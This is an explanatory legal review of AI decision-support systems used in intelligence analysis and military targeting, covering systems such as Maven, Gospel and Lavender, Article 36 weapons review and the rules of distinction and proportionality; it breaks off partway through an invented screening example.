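# Legal review of AI systems used in intelligence analysis and targeting support

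## AI in intelligence analysis and targeting, and the law that applies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models to sort satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, to flag people and places of interest, and to propose targets for attack. A person then decides whether to act on the result. Legal review of these models covers every procedure a state can use to check that the models, and the ways its personnel use them, comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules on surveillance. Most of these procedures predate the models. States designed them to review new weapons, single attacks or the conduct of intelligence officers, and none is a neat fit for a model that only informs someone else's decision.

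### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 report by Blanchard and Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the possible functions of these systems into describing, forecasting and recommending. A program describes when it outlines vehicles in drone video, forecasts when it estimates where a convoy will be tomorrow, and recommends when it ranks fifty buildings by priority. Many systems do only one of these things.

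Armies had decision support software long before the current wave of AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and a reviewer can read the formula. Newer systems instead use models that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Often nobody can trace how an input to such a model led to its output, so reviewers have to rely much more on testing.

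An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters legally because their errors lead to deaths in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military one will attack it unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, a person must believe the output and act on it before anyone is harmed. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on whether that person has the time, information and inclination to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, makes disagreement less likely.

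The boundary can also depend on a system's settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In its manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, while in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target on its own.

### The systems now in use

The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by the data company Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps users select targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by analysing drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen, and how the user can pick one, compare the available aircraft or other units by distance, fuel and time to strike,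 and order the attack in the same program.

Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations for a region or function) uses Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Pentagon figures reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

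Less is known about the Israeli systems. Most of the information comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, mainly in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, and the Israeli military disputes parts of the account.

Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that the legal difficulty lies in the volume of targeting data that Gospel and Lavender can produce.

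Lavender reportedly rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972, it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and officers checked each name only briefly. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and calls its information systems tools for analysts.

Where's Daddy reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list reaches a particular place. According to +972, that place was often the family home.

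Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now work inside such platforms. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, onto classified networks. In Maven, CSIS explains, a language model lets users put questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. During the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

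The Pentagon has since dropped Claude because Anthropic would not give up contract terms against its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Accounts differ on the date. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senior official, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users were comparing ChatGPT with xAI's Grok. An October BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), still presented the migration as recent. Maven kept its name and users while its underlying model changed, so a legal assessment of it from early 2026 may describe software that no longer runs there.

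### One target, from data to strike

The targeting cycle runs from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving targets, to attacking them and assessing the result. Doctrines divide it differently, and in practice the steps overlap and repeat. In a hypothetical case, an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town stores missiles.

The army first has to set an objective, in this case reducing enemy missile fire. Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support for such higher-order goals as more of an aspiration than a reality, though simulations and wargames may shape the goals indirectly.

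The next step is to collect satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and intercepted calls from the area around the warehouse. The case for software is strongest here because people cannot look at all of this data. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. A computer-vision model therefore searches the pictures and flags trucks at the warehouse as possible missile carriers. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with the detections already marked. A person who reviews the detections can correct a false one, but if the model misses something, such as the families who shelter in the building at night, the reviewer may have no sign of the error.

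An analyst then makes a target nomination, proposing a person, building or object as a target before it is checked and approved. A model can draw up the nominations itself. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For individuals, a system may compare someone's movements and contacts with those of people already under suspicion and flag a close match. Even if every entry is sound, the ranking determines which targets staff examine first and which they may never reach.

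Checking the warehouse means comparing the flag with other sources, finding out who lives and works nearby, estimating the damage a given bomb would do and, in many armed forces, consulting a legal adviser. A model can help by mapping hospitals and power lines around the site. It can also mislead in ways that are hard to notice. If two tools draw on the same outdated database, for example, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says the Pentagon reportedly uses AI to evaluate whether an attack on a given target in Iran would be legal, which would make a model part of the step meant to catch earlier errors.

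The recommendation then goes to a person for approval. In Maven, according to Vision of Humanity, an officer reviews it and either authorises the strike or forwards the target package to a higher level. The software may by then also have proposed how to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that decision support has long been used to calculate a weapon's likely effects, and Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions. During the strike, a model can track the target, which matters if people enter the warehouse after approval. Afterwards, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, so an error in one round may carry over into the next.

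Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him at the start of a study. His promise covers the approval step, but not how far software has narrowed the choice beforehand.

The pace of targeting is also relevant. Stanley credits Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes around the clock. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners can prepare and check fixed sites long before a war. CSIS reports that in an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, but CSIS gives no comparable figure for mistakes.

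### Choosing whom to monitor

A surveillance decision follows a similar path, but its initial result is a file. For example, an agency looking for the people who finance an armed group might collect payment records, phone data and social media posts, or run a query, which is a search of information it already holds. A model links accounts to names, compares their contacts with those of known financiers and ranks the results. An analyst picks a few people for closer monitoring. Once a superior approves, or a court where the law requires it, officers begin to read their messages. These people rarely learn that a ranking led to the monitoring, so they can seldom contest it.

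None of this necessarily requires new powers. The Pentagon can already collect material ranging from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) observes, and AI could greatly extend what officials do with it. Limits on collecting, searching and sharing data apply whatever tool an analyst uses, so Axios' statement that existing mass surveillance law does not contemplate AI is too sweeping if it suggests that no law applies. Inference is the harder problem, because a model may derive from thousands of lawfully held records something that no single record contains. Monitoring can also support an attack, as the reported use of phone data in Where's Daddy illustrates.

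### Three rules on attack

The central rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but distinction, proportionality and the basic duty of precaution still bind them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. Governments disagree about some details of these rules.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives. An army barracks is a lawful target, but a bakery where soldiers buy bread is not, unless, for example, the army starts storing ammunition there. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A model's rating cannot settle the question by itself, since a score of 80 out of 100 means little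 to an officer who does not know what it measures or how often it is wrong.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An enemy soldier who carries messages may be a lawful target, but bombing a crowded market to kill that soldier would almost certainly break the rule. The commander must judge from the information reasonably available before the attack, and there is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in the market, but Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for the weighing itself into these systems, and they doubt that developers could.

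Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires armies to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit harm to civilians. Before bombing a shell factory, an army must check that the building still makes shells. It should attack at night if the workers will then be at home and the delay would do little harm to the operation, and it must call off the raid if the target turns out to be civilian. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances. Good software could raise this standard: if a search for recent signs of civilian use takes ten seconds, a commander will struggle to justify skipping it. But commanders under pressure to keep up with a fast stream of target nominations may argue that they had no time for more checks. Assaad and Dorsey hold that the duty cannot be transferred to the machine and that commanders remain responsible for verification whatever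 technology they use.

### The procedures that could check a model

Several procedures could catch a model that leads people to break these rules. In a weapons review, a state assesses whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires treaty parties to do this, but lawyers dispute whether decision-support software counts as a means of warfare. Internal military rules set the tests and approvals an armed force requires for its own AI, including AI that nobody classes as a weapon. Legal advisers, usually judge advocates in the United States, advise commanders on how the law applies to particular attacks. Intelligence oversight consists of the rules and bodies used to check whether intelligence agencies collect, search, keep and share information lawfully. Inspectors general audit and investigate government departments and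 agencies from within, with independence protected by statute, and can examine a programme years after it entered service. After an attack has harmed civilians, as the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, did on 28 February 2026, military investigators and sometimes prosecutors can trace the data and approvals that led to it.

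## Whether Article 36 weapons review covers decision-support systems

Weapons review comes before the other procedures, while a state is still developing or buying a system, so it can keep a flawed model out of the targeting cycle. Lawyers disagree about whether states must also review software that only advises people, because the answer depends on three terms that the treaty doesn't define.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. Because the test covers "some or all" circumstances, a reviewer can do more than approve or reject. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that states must not use in battle anything that would be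 unlawful in all circumstances, and must attach conditions to anything that would be unlawful in some.

According to Klonowska (2022), the drafters left the terms "weapon, means or method of warfare" open on purpose, so that a state could not escape review by designing a tool that fell outside a fixed list. They also declined to create an international body to review new weapons. Each government therefore decides what the terms cover, and governments tend to keep their reviews secret.

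### Weapons and their parts

Most lawyers understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". A list of proposed targets injures nobody by itself, so decision-support software can count as a weapon only as part of a larger system. States generally review whole weapon systems, which raises the question of what counts as part of a system.

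In a 2017 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed treating a component as part of a weapon if it is an "integral element" of it. Their example is a targeting sensor that a state buys and installs as part of a missile system. The missile cannot find its target without the sensor, so a reviewer must examine the two together. The same sensor would not be part of any missile if it were on a reconnaissance drone, sending pictures to an analyst.

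Buchan applies the test to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. The system detects incoming rockets and predicts whether they will land in populated areas. It then works out when an interception would be safe, given the falling debris, decides to fire, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan treats all of this as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it. Predicting where a rocket will land is, on its own, ordinary decision support. If an officer read the prediction on a screen and then chose whether to fire, that would break the chain and make the classification much less certain.

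The separation between decision-support software and a weapon can be quite small. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect such software to fire-control systems, so that it automatically cues a weapon for the user. This software comes close to being an integral element of the weapon system, even though a person still gives the order. The United States, as a matter of policy, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its coverage of decision-support software depends entirely on whether the software counts as part of one.

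### Means of warfare

Lawyers long treated "means of warfare" as nearly synonymous with weapons. On that reading, "means" refers to a weapon's design and "method" to its expected use, so neither term covers equipment that is not a weapon.

The broader reading owes much to *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) by McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed the army's land equipment. He included items that are not weapons but have "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force", such as a vehicle that clears mines ahead of attacking troops. McClelland was interpreting "means or method" as a single phrase, but later writers, including Klonowska and Buchan, cite his wording as the definition of "means" alone. Neither version is treaty text, and a state is free to reject both.

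McClelland also applied the definition to communications software, which was beginning to analyse information as well as carry it. In his view, a system that analyses data about targets and produces a "target solution or profile" falls under Article 36, because it forms part of the decision on what to attack. A system that only stores or transmits the data, or displays the positions of military units without altering the data, does not.

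*Article 36 Reviews* (2017), a report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a wider test. Under this test, a surveillance system is subject to review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process", even if it does not produce a target. A program that searches drone video for vehicles and passes the clips to analysts would meet this test. Under McClelland's approach, a lawyer could still argue that the analysts, rather than the program, produce the target solution.

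Klonowska also draws support from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial expert statement of the law on cyber operations. One of its rules is that states should review cyber means of warfare, which Klonowska reads as evidence that Article 36 has already expanded to tools that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects. The comparison is limited, because malicious code that disables a radar does its damage once someone launches it, whereas a target nomination does none until other people accept it and act.

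### Methods of warfare

A method of warfare is the general way a force uses its weapons or means. Buchan gives high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as examples. The use must be "structural", which excludes the tactics that soldiers choose for a particular fight. McClelland likewise excludes tactics, procedures and rules of engagement (the orders that control when troops may use force) because these vary from one operation to the next.

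Klonowska's book chapter *Article 36* (2022) argues that decision support belongs in this category. In Buchan's summary, the software may well be a means of warfare, but it is at least a method, which is enough for Article 36. The reasoning is that people and software produce military operations together, and that the same outcome would not be possible without the software. Suppose an air force replaces analysts who nominate a few targets a day with a model that nominates hundreds. The aircraft and bombs stay the same, but the model changes which buildings they hit, how many, and how long anyone spends checking each one. These are all changes in how the force uses its weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it regards decision support built into weapon platforms as a means of warfare, and decision support that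 influences how weapons are used as a method.

This route avoids having to decide whether software is equipment, but its boundary with ordinary procedure is unclear. Telling staff to look at the model's list first is a procedure, whereas building an air campaign around the model's lists is a structural change. Many real arrangements lie between these, and a ministry that wanted to avoid a review could describe its arrangement as a workflow.

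Klonowska's chapter proposes reviewing items that meet all four of these criteria: they pose a challenge to applying the law of armed conflict, are integral to military decision-making, have a significant impact on operations, and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. The first criterion is awkward because a state often cannot know whether software creates legal problems until it has reviewed the software. The other three are easier to apply in advance.

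### The dispute over coverage

Buchan concludes that Lavender, Where's Daddy and Gospel are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces and structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. He cites a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in support. There are also several serious arguments that Article 36 does not cover such systems.

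The history of Article 36 gives some support to the view that it covers only weapons. The talks that led to it took place amid concern about particular conventional weapons, McClelland describes it as a way to monitor new weapons against existing law, and states and scholars still call the procedure a weapons review. However, Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja point out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that government experts who met before the negotiations also worried about "the automation of the battlefield". That phrase fits autonomous weapons better than decision-support software, so it is weak evidence that the article covers such software. The treaty's wording is stronger evidence for a broader reading. If "means" and "method" covered only weapons and their use, a mine-clearance vehicle would fall outside the article, and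 the drafters' choice of open terms would have had little effect.

Opponents can also argue that a person still decides, so an unlawful attack results from the officer's judgment, which the rules on precautions already govern, and the software is no more a means of warfare than the officer's briefing notes. Buchan answers that the system affects offensive capability whoever takes the final decision. A rifle also needs a person to decide to fire it. Klonowska adds that automation bias can give a tool great weight in such a decision, and that people who rely on it may lose the skill to work without it. One of Klonowska's examples is facial recognition software that misidentifies some women more often than other people, so its recommendations could lead to unlawful decisions.

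This reply is persuasive, mainly because a weapons review and an officer's check can catch different mistakes. A reviewer with test results from thousands of cases can see that the model fails with a particular group or in a particular kind of terrain, a pattern that may not be visible to an officer checking one recommendation in a single file.

The objection about breadth is harder to answer, because almost everything in a headquarters influences targeting to some degree, including maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Reviewing all of it would overwhelm the review offices, which few states have. Defenders of coverage reply that their tests exclude some tools. Klonowska contrasts a video feed, which only displays information, with target recognition software, which processes it into something a commander can act on. Buchan likewise excludes terrain-mapping software and navigation programs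 for aircraft or ships.

Some versions of the filter work better than others. Targeting staff use maps that mark hospitals and schools to estimate harm to civilians, so the SIPRI test, read literally, could include the software that compiles those maps. McClelland's test excludes that software as long as it displays the data it received without altering them. A state that wanted a workable rule would probably have to combine the two tests and review only software that both changes the content of information and supplies it for targeting decisions.

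In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja accept that some military uses of AI do not fit neatly into the three categories, and warn that a narrow, legalistic reading limits the value of reviews. They favour Copeland's functional approach, which would avoid much of this argument. A state identifies what the software does, asks whether international law regulates that function, and then checks whether its forces can use the software within those rules. Software that proposes people as targets would qualify for review, because the rule of distinction governs the choice of targets. The approach is sensible for a state that wants to review its software, but it does not help against a state that does not want to, because such a state will insist on the wording of the treaty.

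### Five kinds of software under the definitions

The tests for "means" and "method" give different results for the same software. None of the five examples below is a weapon unless someone builds it into one.

| Software | Direct impact on offensive capability (McClelland) | Processes information used in targeting (SIPRI) | Changes the method of warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation tool | Arguable | No | No |
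| Target database | No, if it only stores and displays entries | Probably | Unlikely |
| Gospel | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Lavender | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that summarises intercepts | Yes, if it helps produce target nominations | Yes, if targeting staff use the summaries | Only if a force reorganises its targeting around it |

Buchan excludes navigation software from review because it does not process information for targeting. But navigation software brings a bomber to where it can attack, much as the mine-clearance vehicle in McClelland's example does for tanks. Anyone who accepts that example needs a reason to treat the two differently, and "direct impact" does not obviously provide one. If a navigation unit guides a missile, it belongs in the missile's review under the integral element test.

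McClelland's approach leaves a gap for target databases. Suppose a database holds the coordinates and purpose of several thousand buildings and the date each was last checked. McClelland would leave it outside the definition because it stores and displays this information without changing it. Yet an outdated entry can lead to a strike on the wrong building just as easily as a bad recommendation from a model. Adding a function that ranks the entries, or that combines them with new satellite images to suggest changes, would bring the database within the definition, but a review of that function might never reach the errors already in the entries.

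Gospel and Lavender clearly fit the definition of means of warfare. According to press accounts that Buchan relies on, analysts vet the output of both systems, intelligence officers approve targets, and other staff plan the attacks. These human steps between the software's output and an attack keep it out of the weapon category, but they do not reduce its effect on what the force can attack. Buchan also reports that Israel often paired Lavender with Where's Daddy, reasoning that people are easier to strike at home than in tunnels or bunkers. Regularly attacking people in their homes is a way of using bombs, so a reviewer could examine the combination as a method of warfare even if each program looked harmless by itself. Article 36 does not bind Israel, but the example matters for treaty parties that adopt similar systems.

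The language model is the hardest of the five. A program that summarises intercepted calls changes the content of the information by selecting what to include, so it falls outside McClelland's exclusion for systems that only pass data along. If targeting staff read the summaries, the SIPRI test applies too. If diplomats read them to prepare for trade talks, neither test applies. Both offices may use the same software, and it may have entered service as a general writing aid with no connection to combat.

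*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that policy and legal debates should focus on specific systems and the applications people design and use them for, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This supports reviewing particular uses of a model, as does Klonowska's criterion of intended use in the conduct of hostilities. The practical problem is noticing when the use changes. A state might properly skip a review when it buys a writing aid, but nobody may tell the lawyers when an intelligence cell starts using it to build target files.

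Whether Article 36 covers a decision-support system depends partly on whether the system is "new". According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. Buchan requires one only after a material change. A lighter drone that burns less fuel needs no new review, but software that used to defend a state's own networks and now pursues attackers into theirs does. Under either standard, a language model moved from office correspondence to target files would count as new. It is less clear whether replacing the model underneath a platform such as Maven would count, and that should depend on whether the platform's detections or recommendations change.

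### Who must review, and who does

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I, even when they buy a system abroad. McClelland explains that equipment another army has used for years is still new to the state that buys it, and that the buyer must check a manufacturer's claim of legality for itself. A treaty party that buys an American targeting platform therefore cannot rely on the American assessment, if one exists.

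Boulanin says in a SIPRI statement that fewer than 20 states are known to have a formal mechanism for weapons review. More states may conduct reviews, because Article 36 does not require a standing committee and an official or even a commander can carry one out. Even so, Buchan infers that many parties probably fail to meet the obligation.

States outside the Protocol would owe the same duty if it had become customary law, but the evidence for that is weak. The argument for custom is that courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of it, especially when successive treaties repeat the same rule. A review obligation already appeared in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain explosive projectiles. Buchan counters that the parties have complied poorly, and points to the conduct of non-parties, which carries special weight because it shows what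 states do when no treaty obliges them. Only two non-parties, the United States and Israel, are known to carry out reviews. The United States does so as policy and says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal reviews of new weapons the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means, but has not called them a customary duty.

The ICRC also derives a duty to review from Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. The United States and Israel are parties to these conventions. Buchan agrees that this rule requires states to check new weapons, means and methods before fielding them, but regards the duty as narrower than Article 36 because it covers only the law of armed conflict and does not require review while a system is still under study or development.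 The duty may help in reviewing decision-support systems because states must respect the law whatever tools their forces use. A lawyer could therefore argue for a check without first establishing that the system is a "means" of warfare.

No state appears to have declared publicly that it reviews decision-support systems under Article 36. The descriptions that governments have published mostly concern weapons:

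- Belgium's reviews, as an officer explained on an ICRC blog, cover weapons and weapon systems, including those that do not kill and those already in service whose function changes.
- Denmark's military manual lists weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems.
- The Netherlands and Switzerland said in their 2017 paper that what else belongs under "means" was "up for debate".

Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that states and experts had not yet systematically addressed whether Article 36 reviews cover decision-support systems. Because governments keep their reviews secret, some may examine these systems without saying so. But an army with no public position can also leave them out of its reviews without having to explain why.

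### Proposals for new rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A group of government experts, established in 2016, has met on the subject since 2017. Decision-support systems had no dedicated forum when Blanchard and Bruun surveyed the field in June 2025. International statements on military AI, such as the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, often mention legal reviews but leave each state to decide what to review.

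The UN General Assembly widened the discussion with resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI as a whole.

The ICRC's response, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, takes the view that decision support can be a means or method of warfare. An ICRC representative told The National (2025) that the top priority in its recommendations on these systems was to keep human control and judgment within them. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) reports that a group of legal scholars called for urgent international regulation in the same month as the resolution's deadline for views. They warned that current frameworks do not address the risks that decision support poses to the law of armed conflict and to human judgment. The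 Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises states' submissions without committing any state to a position.

Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process for it, or adopt no specific approach. Adding it to the existing talks would let negotiators draw on years of work on human control over machines. But negotiators in those talks deliberately avoid focusing on any one technology, so they could neglect problems particular to AI, and their mandate covers only autonomous weapons. They would have to either cover only the few decision-support systems that most resemble autonomous weapons or widen the agenda so far that the discussion became superficial. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed.

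The most restrictive proposal comes from a campaign group that takes its name from the treaty provision. In Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, published in 2026, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. The rules they want would:

- prevent AI systems from serving as the primary basis for life and death decisions;
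- recognise a right to keep one's personal data out of military targeting systems;
- require states to make AI-assisted targeting traceable, and to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

A weapons review could not achieve the same result as the proposed halt, because it tests a system against existing law and usually stays secret. The group argues that the claimed benefits for civilians remain hypothetical, while in practice there have so far been more attacks with little human evaluation. A halt would also stop uses that might protect civilians, such as searching for recent signs that families have moved into a building, if the results fed into a target recommendation. The proposal would need to distinguish clearly between software that recommends a target and software that helps someone reject one, but a single program may do both.

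In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for a legally binding agreement on the manufacture and deployment of autonomous and AI-guided weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Software that nominates targets for an officer to approve would come under such an agreement only if negotiators extended its scope beyond those weapons.

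## What a legal review of a decision-support model examines

A state that accepts that Article 36 covers its targeting software still has to decide how to review it. The article prescribes no method, and officials wrote most of the existing guidance with bombs and missiles in mind. As they would for those weapons, reviewers of a model gather evidence about how it behaves, compare its expected use with the law, and then approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

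### Reviewers and their evidence

The reviewer is usually a government lawyer or a committee of officials. According to Buchan, reviewers need not be engineers, but they must be able to make sense of a system's training process, test results and technical specification. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews cites an international Red Cross conference that called for military, legal, environmental and health experts to take part. Reviewing a model that sorts people also requires a statistician and someone who knows how its developers built it. That person often works for the supplier, so the state may have to ask the supplier to explain its own product's weaknesses.

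The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a majority view among its experts that, for cyber tools, advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this works for complex AI, because a field headquarters may be unable to reach the engineers and may lack specialists in areas such as human rights law.

The duty to review a system begins as soon as a state studies it. An early review can be brief, and a closer one follows during development or before purchase. The check before entry into service can be short if the system has already passed review. Software for police work needs a review once the state sees a use for it in armed conflict, so weapons reviewers could first examine a surveillance program after police have used it for years.

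A legal review of an artillery shell draws on ballistics data, measurements of blast and fragments, and medical assessments. A review of a model should examine where the training data came from, who labelled them, how often the model errs in different places and with different groups of people, and what the user sees on the screen. The ICRC's *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a 2019 blog post that does not represent the organisation's formal policy, proposes 16 points to assess. One is whether parts of the software act as proxies for a legal category. A model cannot observe membership of an armed group, so it might rely on frequent calls to a known fighter, but the fighter's doctor and sister make such calls too. Another is "normative inversion", which occurs when software treats everyone as a possible target until something clears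 them, although the law presumes that people are civilians. The post also suggests assessing whether investigators could later reconstruct the inputs and outputs behind a particular use, which is much easier to arrange before the software enters service.

### The law that the reviewer applies

The reviewer first checks whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the system, and then whether its use would break a more general rule. The first check can settle the review of a shell, since a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention may not field one filled with nerve gas. No treaty specifically bans or restricts decision-support software, so the review of a model depends almost entirely on general rules such as distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

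Those rules are hard to apply in advance, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on facts that only the commander will have. Buchan argues that the reviewer should establish whether the system makes compliance harder and warn commanders where it does. His example is Where's Daddy, which supports strikes on people at home and so puts their families and neighbours at risk. He thinks the review should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack and direct commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

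A reviewer has to assess only what the ICRC calls a weapon's "normal or expected use", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. It is harder to tell expected use from misuse with a decision-support model. An officer who approves a list of names without opening the files is misusing the software. But if the software produces names faster than the staff can check them, the ministry can expect officers to approve names without checking, and there is a good case for including that practice in the review.

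Article 36 extends the test to every rule of international law that binds the state, including environmental and human rights law. A system that screens a whole town collects information about thousands of people who have no part in the fighting. Buchan lists unsettled questions, including whether the right to privacy applies to a state's conduct abroad, whether combatants have it in wartime, and when a state may restrict it during hostilities. Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights also have to consider the European Court of Human Rights' test for mass surveillance. A reviewer may be unable to settle these questions, but can still direct commanders to limit the scope, duration and intensity of the monitoring. Governments disagree about whether human rights law belongs in a weapons review. According to the ICRC blog post, the United Kingdom was apparently still considering the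 question in 2019.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Martens Clause is a separate test in a legal review. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers their case. If it were a separate test, a reviewer could reject a system that left people too little of a lethal decision, even if the system broke no other rule. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. An Article 36 review does not cover a system's efficiency, cost or ethics, though a state may assess them separately.

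### Why a model is harder to review than a shell

A model's error rate is much less stable than the distance a shell's fragments fly. An army can measure that distance by firing several hundred shells on a test range, and within known limits the measurements will hold in another country and with another gun crew. A model trained to recognise military trucks from pictures of European roads may do badly in a desert town where traders drive old army lorries. The consequences of an error also depend on the user, because one analyst may treat the model's list as a set of leads while another approves it almost unread.

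Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, and say simulations cannot fully reproduce one either. Developers therefore often work with incomplete, synthetic or biased data. A good test result is evidence of how the model will perform in similar conditions, so the reviewer has to judge how closely real conditions will match those of the test.

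That judgement is difficult when nobody can explain the result. Buchan points out that a system may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but without a technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". Assaad and Dorsey go further and call models whose reasoning nobody can examine ill-suited to military decision-making. This seems too strong if it means that good test results count for little. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work. But doctors are cautious about patients unlike those in the trial, and a reviewer without an explanation cannot easily tell which changes in conditions will make the model fail.

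Opponents may also break into a system during development, or change how a person or object looks so that the software misreads it. Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered to make a system classify it as a military transport vehicle. Reviewers therefore need results from tests in which skilled people tried to fool the model, as well as its results on ordinary data.

A supplier may replace a model several times a year, whereas a shell's design can stay the same for decades. Some systems also keep learning from new data while in service, so their behaviour can change without an update.

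### An invented example: screening 100,000 people

Suppose a defence ministry plans to use a model to look for fighters in two regions, each with 100,000 inhabitants. Fighters make up 2% of the inhabitants in one region and 0.2% in the other. In tests, the model flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. All these numbers are invented.

| | 2% are fighters | 0.2% are fighters |
|---|---|---|
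| Fighters | 2,000 | 200 |
| Other people | 98,000 | 99,800 |
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
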